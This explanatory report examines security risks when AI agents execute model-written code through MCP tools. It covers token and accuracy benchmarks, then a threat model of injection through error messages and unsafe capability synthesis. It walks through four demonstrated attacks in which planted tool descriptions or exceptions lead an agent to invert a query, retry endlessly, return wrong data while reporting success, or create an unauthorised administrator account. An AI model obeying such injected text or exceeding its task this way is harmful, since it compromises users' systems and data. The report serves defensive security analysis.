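# Security Risks of Letting AI Agents Run the Code They Write: Injection Through Error Messages and Unsafe Capability Synthesis

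## How agents came to run programs written by a model

An AI agent is software in which a large language model works through a task by using other software, such as by searching a database, editing a file or sending a message. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the agent runtime, reads that text, carries out the actions it describes and returns the results to the model. Since 2025, several large vendors have let the model describe its actions as a program, usually in Python or JavaScript, which the runtime executes. This saves tokens and often time, but it creates two security problems. Attackers can plant instructions in an error message, which the model reads before it rewrites a failed program. The model can also write code that obtains a capability its task did not require. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) call the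 first problem exception-mediated code injection and the second unsafe capability synthesis.

### Tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

A tool is a function that the runtime offers to the model with a name, a description and a list of parameters. In *Code Mode*, a post for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Varda and Pai explain how a model calls one. Developers train the model to produce a special marker that announces a tool call, then a short structured message with the tool's name and arguments, then a closing marker. The runtime then pauses the model, performs the call and places the result in the model's input. For example, a model asked about the weather in Austin calls a weather tool with the city as its argument, receives a temperature of 93 degrees Fahrenheit, and writes its answer. In this method, called tool-by-tool calling, the model receives each result before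 it chooses the next step.

Developers used to write a custom integration for each new tool they connected to an agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic launched in November 2024, replaced that work with a common standard. On request, a separate program called an MCP server lists the name, description and parameter format of each of its tools, and the agent then calls a tool by name (Dunkel, *DADL*, 2026). By July 2026, MCP's developer kits had passed 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

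As tool use grew, fitting tool definitions and results into the model's context window became a problem. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Usually every tool definition is loaded into the window, whether or not the task needs it. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of five servers with 58 tools between them, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts. Results take up tokens too. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes a user who wants a meeting transcript moved from Google Drive to a customer record in Salesforce. The transcript enters the window as the result of the first call, and the model then has to write it out again as the argument of the second. For a two-hour meeting, this can add 50,000 tokens,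 and the model is more likely to make mistakes when copying long text.

### The same task in two designs

Felendler and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for summary statistics from a CSV file (a plain-text table) of several gigabytes. Under tool-by-tool calling, the model uses a file tool to fetch some rows, and those rows enter its context window. The whole file won't fit, so unless somebody has already built a tool that computes the exact statistics requested, the model must fetch the file piece by piece and keep running totals in its own text. In code-execution mode, the model writes a short program that opens the file and does the arithmetic. The model receives a few numbers, and the rows stay out of its context window.

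Felendler and colleagues call the second design CE-MCP and divide it into four phases, the first of which is the search for tools. This search starts after the user's request arrives, whereas a conventional MCP agent loads its tool definitions before the user has typed anything. In Anthropic's version, the agent looks through a folder that holds one subfolder per server and one file per tool, and opens only the files it needs. For the CSV task, it finds a server that can read files. Cloudflare's first version instead turned all the connected tools into a single programming interface and showed the model the whole interface.

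Next the model writes the program. It can call each tool as an ordinary function, so one script can load the file, drop the unwanted rows, compute the statistics and format the answer. The model has to write the loops and conditions before it sees any results, whereas an agent that calls one tool at a time can look at each result and change its plan.

The runtime then executes the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a running program can reach. Cloudflare, for example, creates a new JavaScript environment for each program, which takes a few milliseconds, and blocks its access to the internet. The program can reach the outside world only by calling the functions that represent its connected tools. The runtime handles each call and adds the access keys itself, so the generated code never holds a key it could leak. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) uses only an ordinary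 process with resource limits, which is adequate for an experiment with simulated tools. Both sandboxes leave the connected tools usable, because the program needs them to do its job.

In the last phase, if the program finishes, the runtime returns its output to the model, which checks it against the request. If the program fails, the runtime returns an exception, an error report that usually includes some free text. A script for the CSV task might ask for a column called "price" when the file has "Price", and Python would stop and report the missing name. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, documentation from July 2025, includes a plain sample that gives the type of error and a few words naming the variable the program had failed to define.

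In the regeneration loop, the model reads the error text and writes a revised program, which the runtime executes. The loop repeats until a program succeeds or the runtime reaches its retry limit. Rai, for instance, allowed three executions per task.

Python generates the message about a missing column, but when a tool raises an exception, the text comes from whoever operates the tool or from the data it was handling. That text could carry an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or a tool result. A model processes tool results much as it processes a user's message, apart from the markers around them, and it may follow instructions they contain. In the regeneration loop, the model receives the error text just before it writes its next program.

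### From research idea to default setting

Before any of these products existed, researchers had proposed that agents act by writing code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) cites CodeAct, a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues that reported up to 20% higher task success with 30% fewer turns on tasks that need several tools. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, built its smolagents library around the same idea in 2024.

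Cloudflare's *Code Mode*, a post by Varda and Pai published on 26 September 2025, brought the idea to MCP. They argue that models have seen code from millions of real projects in training, but that most of the tool calls they have seen are contrived examples written by the models' own developers. They compare tool calling to giving Shakespeare a month's course in Mandarin and then asking him to write a play in it.

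Anthropic's post on code execution followed on 4 November 2025. In it, Anthropic acknowledged Cloudflare's similar findings, and Carey describes Anthropic's work as independent in a later Cloudflare post, also called *Code Mode*. Anthropic gave an example in which an agent loads a few tool definitions instead of all of them, cutting token use by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000. This figure is not an average over real tasks. Anthropic also warned that running generated code requires sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, more so than direct tool calls do. It then released the feature in beta as "programmatic tool calling", under a version label dated 20 November 2025. Developers must mark each tool that code may call.

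On 26 March 2026, Cloudflare made code mode available by default on all its MCP server portals, which put several servers behind one address (*Code mode for MCP server portals*, 2026). Clients still have to request it when they connect, but administrators who do not want it available must now turn it off. Cloudflare also offers its entire API this way. According to Cloudflare TV's *Code Mode*, an agent can reach the API's more than 2,500 operations through two tools and roughly 1,000 tokens. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* describes servers that run model-written code for any MCP client, so an agent does not need its own sandbox.

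According to Anthropic's documentation, programmatic tool calling now requires a version of the code tool dated January 2026 or later, and the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 does not support it. Customers can get the underlying code execution directly from Anthropic, through its platform on Amazon's cloud, or through its listing on Microsoft Foundry. Claude's web search and web fetch tools can now also filter their results with code before the model reads them. When they do, Anthropic sets up the code execution automatically, so a developer who asked only for web search may be running model-written programs.

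MCP standardises how servers describe tools and how agents call them, but it does not specify how much of this information a runtime must show the model, so vendors could build code execution on top of it. The main change in the specification of 28 July 2026, a "stateless" core in which any server machine can answer any request, does not concern code execution (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The 400 million monthly downloads count every use of MCP, so they do not measure how many agents run in code-execution mode.

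### What developers gain, and where they lose

Vendors' other measurements show smaller gains than the 98.7% example. Anthropic reported that average token use on complex research tasks fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297, while accuracy on an internal knowledge retrieval test rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. *编程式工具调用*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's documentation, gives an average performance gain of 11% with 24% fewer input tokens on two web research benchmarks. Savings on tool definitions alone can be far larger. Dunkel calculated that presenting a catalogue of 1,833 tools to a model takes about 142,000 tokens in the usual way and about 1,000 through a code interface, though each search and each program then uses additional tokens.

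Felendler and colleagues ran both designs on MCP-Bench, a benchmark of tasks on real MCP servers. They chose 10 servers, with 20 tasks that use one server, 10 that use two and 4 that use three, and tested three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Code-execution mode used fewer tokens and less time on average with every model, and it saved more tokens as the number of servers grew. Tool-by-tool agents often needed dozens of turns for tasks that code-execution agents finished in one. But code-execution mode produced more unusually slow runs, mostly when the agent had a large set of tools to search.

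Three instances of GPT-4o judged the quality of the work to be about equal in most settings, whether the agent wrote a program or called tools one at a time. On some of the three-server tasks, the program missed a conditional branch, a mistake that a tool-by-tool agent could correct at its next step. Calling tools one at a time also sometimes worked better on Wikipedia and Reddit tasks, where the agent has to read, judge relevance and summarise between calls. Code suited arithmetic, unit conversion and tasks in which one result triggers many independent lookups. Four three-server tasks are too few to show how often programs miss a branch.

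Patel and colleagues tested a wider range of models, 14 in all, released between November 2024 and July 2026. They used 309 entries from the fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL v4), which checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. Eleven models did at least as well with code as with ordinary calls. The largest gains were for GPT-5.6 Sol, which rose from 72.2% to 82.8%, and GPT-5.6 Terra, which rose from 73.5% to 84.1%. However, both started low compared with GPT-4o, a much older model that scored 81.9% with ordinary calls.

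The other three models did far worse with code. GPT-4o fell to 55.0%, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 79.3% to 55.0%. All three wrote the two-character code for a line break instead of an actual new line, which crashed any program longer than one line. Because of these three, the average for all 14 models falls slightly with code, from 78.6% to 77.0%. For the other 11, it rises from 78.0% to 82.3%.

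Felendler and colleagues also used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two of their three models, and saw no comparable collapse. The most likely explanation is the regeneration loop. Patel and colleagues gave each program a single attempt and scored a crash as a failure, whereas the agent in the MCP-Bench study could read the error and try again. The two studies differ in other ways too, so this is an inference, but it suggests that the agent's success depends partly on the loop and that a developer could not simply remove it.

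In the same study, the advantage of code depended on the number of calls. With ordinary calling, Claude Sonnet 5 completed up to 70 simultaneous calls, but its accuracy dropped to 75% at 72 calls and it failed entirely at 100. With a program, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol had no such limit. Code used more tokens than ordinary calling below about 26 calls, because the instructions for writing it are long, and fewer above that. At 48 calls, code used 3,535 tokens and ordinary calling used 5,097. For chains of dependent calls, code took roughly half the time for most models but 2.8 times as long for GPT-5, which used the extra time for extended reasoning. On these chains, code raised Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy from 80.8% to 96.2% but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's from 88.5% to 73.1%, on only 52 entries. The functions in this benchmark only return their own arguments, so it tests whether a model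 can write correct calls and is weak evidence of how the model handles real data that calls return.

In a comparison at Apple, the benefit of code execution over structured calls also depended on the model. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that involve images and a catalogue of 511 tools. With code execution, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained 7.7 points, the largest Qwen 3.5 model gained 6.6, and GPT-5.4 gained 1.2. Kimi 2.6 did better with structured calls. The structured mode also included a tool for running code, which may have narrowed the gaps.

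In November 2026, Rai, an independent researcher, published the most controlled comparison. It used 12 simulated servers with 42 tools, three openly available models, and 119 tasks that Rai had set aside before fixing the analysis plan. The table gives the results, including those from a rerun without the descriptions of what each tool returns.

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | Nemotron-3-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
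| Success, tool by tool | 85.7% | 86.6% | 36.1% |
| Success, code | 99.2% | 89.1% | 55.5% |
| Success, code without return descriptions | 97.5% | 66.4% | 16.0% |
| Tokens per task, tool by tool | 26,602 | 16,779 | 74,608 |
| Tokens per task, code | 4,362 | 5,112 | 7,553 |
| Median seconds, tool by tool | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Median seconds, code | 3.6 | 6.4 | 4.6 |

Token use fell by 70% to 90%. Success rates clearly improved for Qwen and Nemotron, but Gemma's improvement was within the margin of error. Gemma was also slower with code, and one run took 890 seconds. The tasks come from only 21 templates and the simulated tools respond instantly, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real servers. The advantage of code execution grew with the number of tools. In a small trial of ten tasks with Qwen, tool-by-tool calling used about 148,000 tokens per task at 200 tools and overflowed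 the context window at 2,000. Code-execution mode completed nine of the ten tasks at 2,000 tools, using about 12,000 tokens per task.

The third row of the table matters most to anyone building such a system. A model that writes a whole program in advance needs a description of what each function returns, including whether it is a list or a single record and what its fields are called. When Rai withheld that information, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with ordinary calls. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand. MCP servers can declare the format of their results, and the July 2026 changes let them do so more freely (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Rai did not test how much of the gain such declarations would deliver.

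## Where untrusted text can turn into running code

When a model writes programs, it relies on tool descriptions and error messages that other people supply. In February 2026, Felendler and colleagues published what they describe as the first threat model for agents in code-execution mode. A threat model sets out what an attacker can control, what the defender may rely on and which attacks could follow.

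### What the attacker controls

Felendler and colleagues assume that the attacker controls everything that reaches the agent from outside. That includes the file and folder names the agent finds while searching for tools, the tools' metadata, their results, their exception messages and even the user's request. The attacker may want to change the program the model writes, change how it runs, spoil the task's result or execute arbitrary code.

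The threat model divides the system into three levels of trust. All outside inputs are untrusted. The sandbox is conditionally trusted. The attacker does not control it at the start, but the defender can rely on it only if its isolation and runtime controls work. The runtime's own logic, excluding the generated code, is trusted, so the threat model does not cover bugs in that logic.

Few real attackers would control all of these inputs. An attacker who operates a malicious tool can write any exception they like, but one who can only post a product review or file a support ticket needs an error message that repeats their text. Such messages are common. For example, when Python fails to convert text to a number, its error message quotes the text.

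Felendler and colleagues sort the attacks using MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a framework that divides an agent system into seven layers. The layers, from L1 to L7, are the foundation model, data operations, the agent framework, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of tools and other agents.

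The table lists their sixteen classes. The first four groups follow the four phases of the workflow, and the last covers what a malicious program can do once it is running.

| Phase | Class | What happens | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool search | P1.1 | File or folder names contain hidden instructions | L2 |
| Tool search | P1.2 | A misleading tool name makes the model choose or use the tool wrongly | L3 |
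| Writing the program | P2.1 | Requests, earlier context, retrieved data or tool text steer the code | L1 |
| Writing the program | P2.2 | A tool's exception contains false diagnoses or instructions | L5 |
| Execution | P3.1 | The program runs a tool result as part of its code | L7 |
| Execution | P3.2 | A tool result alters a shell command or database query | L7 |
| Execution | P3.3 | An encoded or delayed payload gets past checks made before execution | L6 |
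| Returning the result | P4.1 | False values change how the agent filters, ranks or branches | L2 |
| Returning the result | P4.2 | An oddly structured response makes the agent misread it | L3 |
| Returning the result | P4.3 | A response contains false roles, permissions or tokens | L3 |
| Runtime impact | P5.1 | The program evaluates the attacker's text as code | L6 |
| Runtime impact | P5.2 | The program uses modules that reach the operating system | L6 |
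| Runtime impact | P5.3 | The program sends sensitive data out | L7 |
| Runtime impact | P5.4 | The program opens files outside its intended scope | L4 |
| Runtime impact | P5.5 | The program uses up processor time or memory | L4 |
| Runtime impact | P5.6 | The program looks for a way out of the sandbox | L4 |

Ten of the classes are ways for an attack to get in and six are consequences, so a single attack will often combine several. A false diagnosis in an exception (P2.2) might lead the model to write a program that sends data out (P5.3). Some classes also affect agents that call tools one at a time. For example, false values in a tool result can mislead either kind of agent.

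Felendler and colleagues argue that code execution moves the main risk from the foundation model to the agent framework and to security and compliance. The classes support this only weakly, because the deployment and ecosystem layers have three classes each, the same as the two layers the researchers single out. The number of classes is in any case a poor measure of risk.

### Two threats and their labels

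Felendler and colleagues emphasise two threats in their abstract, exception-mediated code injection and unsafe capability synthesis. Neither appears under that name among the sixteen classes. Felendler and colleagues do not formally define either term, so the definitions below draw on how they use them.

Exception-mediated code injection is an indirect prompt injection delivered through an error message. It works only if the attacker influences the error text, the runtime passes that text to the model, and the model acts on it when writing its next program, which the runtime then executes.

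P2.2 is the closest class, but its definition covers only the change in the agent's plan, not the execution of code. Felendler and colleagues label their demonstration of this threat P4.3, the class for false roles and permissions. In that demonstration, an exception from a database tool led the agent to create an administrator account. P2.2 fits better, because the model followed an instruction from the tool, and the tool did not misreport anyone's permissions.

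The word "injection" can also mislead. In traditional code injection, a program copies an attacker's text into a command and an interpreter runs it, as in P3.1 and P3.2. The survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "code injection" more broadly, for any case where an agent generates and runs code derived from untrusted input. Exception-mediated injection fits this broader meaning. The attacker can describe a goal in ordinary English and leave the model to write the code, so searching the program for the attacker's words may find nothing.

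Unsafe capability synthesis means that generated code obtains a power the task did not call for. In the narrow sense, the code gets this power from the programming language, either by evaluating text as code (P5.1) or by using a module that gives access to the operating system (P5.2). Felendler and colleagues seem to mean this narrow sense when they once call the threat "unsafe import synthesis".

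In the broad sense, the program gets the power by combining tools it is allowed to use. Suppose an agent has one tool that reads private documents and another that posts to a public channel. A program that passes the first tool's output to the second can publish the documents, though nobody meant to give the agent that power. The administrator account is another example, since the program created it with the server's own tools. A check for forbidden imports would miss both programs because neither needs to import anything dangerous.

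Unsafe capability synthesis can occur without an attacker. A model might import a module that runs system commands because that is the shortest way to finish its task. The same import may be appropriate for a task that manages files but unsafe for one that only calculates an average, so an inspector has to know the request as well as the code.

### The regeneration loop as a recurrence

Felendler and colleagues describe the regeneration loop in words. It can also be written as a recurrence, in notation that is not theirs:

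pₖ₊₁ = M(q, T, pₖ, eₖ)

Here M is the model, q is the user's request, T is the set of tool descriptions, pₖ is the program that just failed and eₖ is its error. The first program is p₁ = M(q, T), since there is no error yet.

If the user is honest, the attacker's text enters through the tool descriptions T and the error message eₖ. The tool descriptions usually stay the same during a task, but each failure produces a new error. A malicious tool also receives the arguments of each call, so it can adapt its next exception to what the last program did. Because the program pₖ is an input to the next round, a harmful change to it can persist even if the next error message is clean.

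Tool-by-tool calling has the same form. The main difference is that the model outputs a single call instead of a program. *AgentVisor* (2026), a paper on defending agents against prompt injection, describes the next tool call as a function of the system's instructions, the user's query, the history of earlier calls and observations, and any outside material the agent has retrieved. An error from a failed call is one of those observations.

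Under the July 2026 MCP specification, agents should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). An earlier change to the standard, *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (GitHub user fredericbarthelet, 2025), increased the amount of error text that models see. It gives the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects a date in the past. The coding tool Cursor often sent the same bad date three times because its model never received the explanation.

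Some runtimes add their own advice when an error occurs. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) sorts common errors into six categories, such as a missing file or a timeout. It then fills in the recovery template for the error's category, which can include the error message, and inserts the result as a system message just before the model's next turn. System messages normally carry the developer's instructions, so if an attacker wrote the error message, this step could give their words more authority.

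Legitimate software also often returns error messages that tell the reader what to do. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, used OpenAI's Codex agents to label 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers and found that 949 suggest a next step, such as running a command or waiting before retrying. When they gave messages like these to five OpenAI models that called tools one at a time, the models tended to take the suggested step if they could, and often stopped working if they could not. A defence that treats every instruction in an error message as an attack would therefore block a lot of useful advice.

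Error messages can also influence a conventional agent, because it reads them before choosing its next call. If an error tells the agent to create an account and it has a tool for doing so, it can request that tool. Felendler and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that their exception attack is exclusive to code-execution mode. They argue that a conventional agent treats exceptions as feedback and does not execute them, but an agent in code-execution mode does not execute the error text either.

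The main difference is that a program can do more before anyone can intervene. A conventional agent proposes one call at a time, and a person or the runtime can refuse it. A program may contain dozens of calls, with loops and conditions between them, and by default neither the model nor the user reviews the steps while it runs. Felendler and colleagues write that when a conventional agent fails repeatedly, a person can step in between attempts, whereas the regeneration loop is automatic.

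Human review between tool calls may provide little protection in practice. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and many agents run unattended. Anthropic found that its users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not measure how many attacks people would miss, but it suggests that many users approve calls out of habit.

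### How code changes an agent's authority

An agent that calls tools one at a time can do only what its tools allow. The runtime has a list of every tool and the format of its arguments, and it can refuse any call. An agent that writes code can use those tools and also do anything the programming language can do inside the sandbox. Ordinary Python can open files, make network connections and start other programs. What the agent can do therefore depends partly on whether the sandbox's designer remembered to remove abilities like these.

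Code also makes it easy to repeat and combine actions. A loop can delete ten thousand records as easily as one, and a program can send one tool's output directly to another. If a user approves the whole program at once, that approval covers every action in it, including those that depend on data nobody has seen yet.

The distinction between the two designs is less clear than this suggests. A conventional agent may have a tool that runs shell commands or accepts database queries. The Model Context Protocol specification uses a database query tool as an example. A database query is a small program, and checking the format of the tool's arguments confirms only that the query is text. An agent with tools like these already has much of the authority that code-execution mode would give it.

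Dunkel's DADL is a file format that describes the operations of a web service. A shared runtime reads these files and lets the model write JavaScript that calls the operations. The runtime exposes only two tools to the agent's software, one that searches the catalogue and one that executes a program. According to Dunkel, rules enforced outside the runtime can therefore no longer allow or forbid individual tools by name. Approval screens and logs designed for one entry per tool also stop working as intended unless someone adapts them to the calls inside the program.

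Dunkel's design makes inspection harder, though still possible. A conventional runtime can compare each call with a fixed format, but here the runtime has to analyse the structure of the code before running it to work out which calls it might make. An injected instruction can also do more in code-execution mode. Rather than just trying to trigger a known tool, as it would in a conventional agent, it can lead to an unexpected sequence of calls, even though the runtime still checks each one.

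To restore some control, Dunkel labels operations as "read", "write", "admin" or "dangerous". Before each call, the runtime checks the label against the user's role and logs the outcome. A program approved as read-only still cannot perform a dangerous operation unless the user has permission. But the labels have to be right, and the runtime does not infer missing ones. Dunkel gives the example of an address that resets a cache when it receives what looks like an ordinary read request.

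The files also list every web address that a program can reach through them, so a reviewer can see them all in advance. This limits unsafe capability synthesis in the broad sense but does not prevent it, because the files do not determine which operations a program will call, in what order or how often. If a user may read private documents and post messages, a program can publish the documents even though each call passes its check.

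For the narrow sense, Dunkel relies on a sandbox that blocks imports, file access, direct network access and the evaluation of text as code. It also limits running time and the number of calls. He offers no security proof and says it is an open question whether the sandbox can resist hostile programs.

A runtime can keep some control over individual tools. Under Anthropic's marking rule, for example, a developer could leave a payment tool unmarked so that generated programs can't call it. But that choice applies to all generated programs, so any of them can call a marked tool, including a harmful one.

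### What code keeps away from the model

Code-execution mode also has a security advantage, because by default the model sees only what the program logs or returns, as Anthropic notes. In the earlier meeting-transcript example, a conventional agent reads the whole transcript, including any instructions an attacker has hidden in it, whereas a program can copy the transcript without passing its text to the model.

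*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a web agent called Baya. Baya writes a Python program before it sees anything on the live website and tests it on simulated responses. A separate process then runs the program on the real site. Text from the site can fill in values or select one of the program's existing branches, but it cannot add new operations.

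They compared Baya with agents that read each page or response before choosing their next action. They tested three models on 84 attacks from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections hidden in web content. Baya never took a step towards the attacker's goal. On average, agents that used only a browser took one in 25.5% of cases, and agents that could also use the same programming interface as Baya took one in 16.2%, so access to the interface does not explain Baya's result. Complete attacks were rare for every agent, and the only success rate above zero was 5.6%, for one model on one site.

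In a separate set of ordinary tasks, 616 of 627 programs ran without showing any website content to a model. The other 11 asked a model to interpret text, for example to classify a review, but that model had no tools and could only return a value. An attacker could still influence that value, which Chow and colleagues do not try to prevent, so false data of the kind in P4.1 remains a threat.

Baya still needs error messages, because a program that works on simulated responses may fail on the real site. It can rewrite a failed program up to three times. The model sees only diagnoses that the trusted interface generates, such as the name of a missing field, and never text from the site's users. An interface that repeated an attacker's words in an error would break the rules Chow and colleagues set for it, and their threat model excludes that case. They also assume the website's operator is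 honest.

Felendler and colleagues assume the opposite on both points. In their threat model, the tool's operator may be the attacker, and the runtime usually passes exceptions to the model word for word. An ordinary agent connected to other people's MCP servers is closer to that situation than to Baya, whose designers built each site's interface by hand. Baya's 0% is good evidence that a model is safer when it writes its program before reading untrusted content, but it doesn't measure how safe an agent is when an error can return hostile text.

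Ordinary code-execution agents can also reopen the channel from untrusted text to code when the model writes a short program to look at some data, prints the result and then writes a second program based on what it sees. Some tasks require this. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says. The agent has to read the email before it can write the rest of the program.

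### What a threat model can establish

Felendler and colleagues use a threat model to show that a route exists from a tool's exception to the model's context and then to a new program that the runtime executes. They also show that a sandbox alone cannot block this route, because the new program can do harm with tools that the sandbox is supposed to leave available.

This analysis cannot establish how likely an attack is to succeed. An attacker has to get text into an error, the runtime has to pass it on, the model has to follow it, and the sandbox and tools have to permit the harmful action. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. Felendler and colleagues assume that the attacker controls exception messages, which in effect sets the first probability to one. The others depend on the model, the runtime and the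 tools, so only tests can measure them.

The list of classes is also incomplete, as Felendler and colleagues say they chose representative threats and did not try to list every attack. Their appendix marks six of the seven MAESTRO layers, which contain 13 of the 16 classes, as tested in practice, but their evaluation reports only four attacks, labelled P1.1, P2.1, P3.2 and P4.3. Marking P2.2 as tested is reasonable, since the attack labelled P4.3 used an exception. But they report no attack in which a program evaluated hostile text as code or imported a dangerous module, so they support their case for unsafe capability synthesis in the narrow sense only with argument.

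## Four demonstrated attacks on a code-executing agent

Felendler and colleagues tested part of their threat model on a small database that records which users can open which doors. They built an MCP server for it, made one part of the server malicious at a time, and gave an ordinary request to an agent in code-execution mode. In the most serious case, the user asked for a list of people, and the agent created an administrator account with access to the doors before fetching the list.

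### The door database and the definition of success

The server offered six tools, one each for describing the database's tables, querying them, opening the connection, refreshing the session, adding a user, and giving a user access to a door. One of the attacks also used a tool that looks up a user's passkey.

Felendler and colleagues built their agent by extending Anthropic's published design, so it found tools by looking through folders and files. They ran the attacks with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but not GPT-4.1 mini, which they had used in their performance tests. For each attack they changed only the malicious component and kept the agent, the user's request and the other tools the same, so it is fairly easy to trace each outcome to the planted material.

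An attack counted as successful if the agent departed from its expected behaviour. This covered running a query the user did not intend, endlessly rewriting a failed program, changing records without authorisation, and returning a wrong answer while reporting success. This broad definition gives a wrong list the same weight as an unauthorised administrator, and an agent can return a wrong list with no attacker involved.

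### A misleading file and an impossible instruction

For the first attack, Felendler and colleagues added a file to the folders that the agent searches for tools. They gave it a name urging the reader to open it before planning, and a description containing an instruction to reverse the condition in the user's query. When the user asked for everyone with access to door C, the agent wrote and ran a query for records where the door is *not* C, then reported that it had completed the task. The sandbox didn't block the query because the agent was allowed to query this database. A user who didn't already know who could open door C would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

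The instruction was in the description, and the file's name only drew the agent's attention. The attack therefore does not show that a name alone can change a program, although Felendler and colleagues use it to represent P1.1, their class for hidden instructions in file and folder names.

Their second attack kept the agent from finishing. In the connection tool's description, they wrote that the agent must always refresh the session right after connecting, to validate the connection. Refreshing the session actually cancelled the connection, so every later query failed. The agent wrote a program that followed the description. When that program failed, the model wrote another that followed the same description. Felendler and colleagues report that this continued indefinitely and that the agent never ran the user's query.

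The false instruction is in the tool descriptions (T in the recurrence given earlier), so the error messages do not have to contain anything hostile. A filter that searches for suspicious wording would probably miss the instruction, because an honest developer who misunderstood the session tool could write the same sentence.

The runtime determines whether such a loop ends. Rai's runtime allowed three executions per task, so it would have stopped after the third failure. The user would still have no answer, but the attacker could waste only the time and tokens used by three programs.

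### A false passkey

The passkey attack used false data rather than instructions. The lookup tool is documented as returning the passkey of whichever user the agent names, but Felendler and colleagues made it return John's passkey when the agent asked for Emma's. When the user asked which doors Emma could open, the agent's program looked up her passkey, put the result into a database query, and returned the doors that John's passkey opens. A reviewer who read the program would have found nothing wrong with it, because the fault was in the data that passed from one tool to the next.

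Felendler and colleagues classify this attack as P3.2, in which a tool result alters a shell command or database query. In a typical P3.2 attack, the value contains fragments of the query language that make the database perform an operation the programmer never wrote. John's passkey contained no such fragments. The query kept its intended structure and only its answer was wrong, so the attack fits better under P4.1, the class for false values that mislead an agent. This means none of the four attacks used a tool result to change the structure of a command.

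They also classify the harm as a loss of integrity, meaning the information was wrong. But the user learned, without asking, which doors John could open, and this would breach confidentiality if the user had no right to know.

### An exception that creates an administrator

The last attack is a complete example of exception-mediated code injection. The user requested a list of users with access to door C (q). The first program, p₁, called the tool that describes the database's tables. The tool supplied a correct description and then raised an exception. The exception's text, e₁, began like a normal database error and ended with an instruction to create an administrator with full access.

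The runtime copied this text word for word into the model's context, as it would have done with a message about a missing column. The model then wrote a second program, p₂, which added the new user, gave that user access to the doors, and then ran the original query. The person who made the request may therefore have received the expected list with no sign that anything else had happened.

The sandbox allowed access to the two tools that change records, so the attacker did not need to escape it. The program also did not need to steal a password or access key, so Cloudflare's practice of keeping keys out of generated code would not have helped.

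The user's task only required reading. If the agent had been connected only to the read tools, no error message could have led it to create an account through this server. A check on the user's permissions, like the one Dunkel built into DADL, would have stopped the program if the user was not allowed to create accounts, but not if the user was an administrator. The November 2025 Model Context Protocol specification, then in force, advised runtimes to ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. A runtime that asked for confirmation of each such call inside a program could have stopped this one before it created the account.

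### Limits of the experiment

In the exception attack, the tool that raised the exception and the tools that created the administrator were on the same server. An attacker who controlled that whole server could have added the administrator directly. Similarly, a malicious database server could return the wrong list of users or refuse a connection without involving an agent.

Working through the agent gives attackers new power when they control less than the whole server. They might operate one minor tool connected to the same agent as a company's access system, or control only some text that an error message repeats. The mechanism should work in these cases too, since the model reads all the error text in the same context. But Felendler and colleagues describe no trial in which a malicious server used the agent to attack a separate, legitimate one.

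The paper reports that success rates were consistent across the two models, but it gives neither the rates nor the number of trials. Without the number of trials, a reader cannot tell whether an attack works nearly always or only often. If an attack succeeds in all n independent trials, the lower 95% confidence limit on its true success rate is 0.05^(1/n), which is 55% for five trials and 86% for 20. The paper also reports that its proposed defences blocked the attacks in all trials, again without giving a count.

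Felendler and colleagues tested the attacks on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, though their abstract refers to "multiple LLMs". OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove both models from ChatGPT on 13 February, the same month the paper was published, but developers could still use them through its API.

Felendler and colleagues conclude from the similar success rates that the failures come mainly from the architecture rather than the particular model. Two related models are weak evidence for that. The conclusion is reasonable for the passkey attack, which does not require the attacker to persuade the model of anything. It is much weaker for the exception attack, which works only if the model follows an instruction unrelated to the user's request. A model that ignored the instruction would have defeated the attack on the same architecture.

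The experiment also doesn't test dangerous imports or the evaluation of text as code, the threats most specific to code, although the appendix marks their layer as tested. The agent did all the harm with database queries and tool calls, which an agent that calls tools one at a time can also make.

### Do the attacks require code execution?

Felendler and colleagues mark the misleading file and the impossible instruction as effective against both conventional and code-executing agents. They mark the false passkey and the malicious exception as effective only in code-execution mode, with a dash in the column for conventional agents. Elsewhere they use a dash for a layer they analysed but did not test, so it is unclear whether a conventional agent resisted these two attacks or never faced them. They describe no trial of either attack on a conventional agent, and for the exception they support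 their claim with an argument about how conventional agents treat errors.

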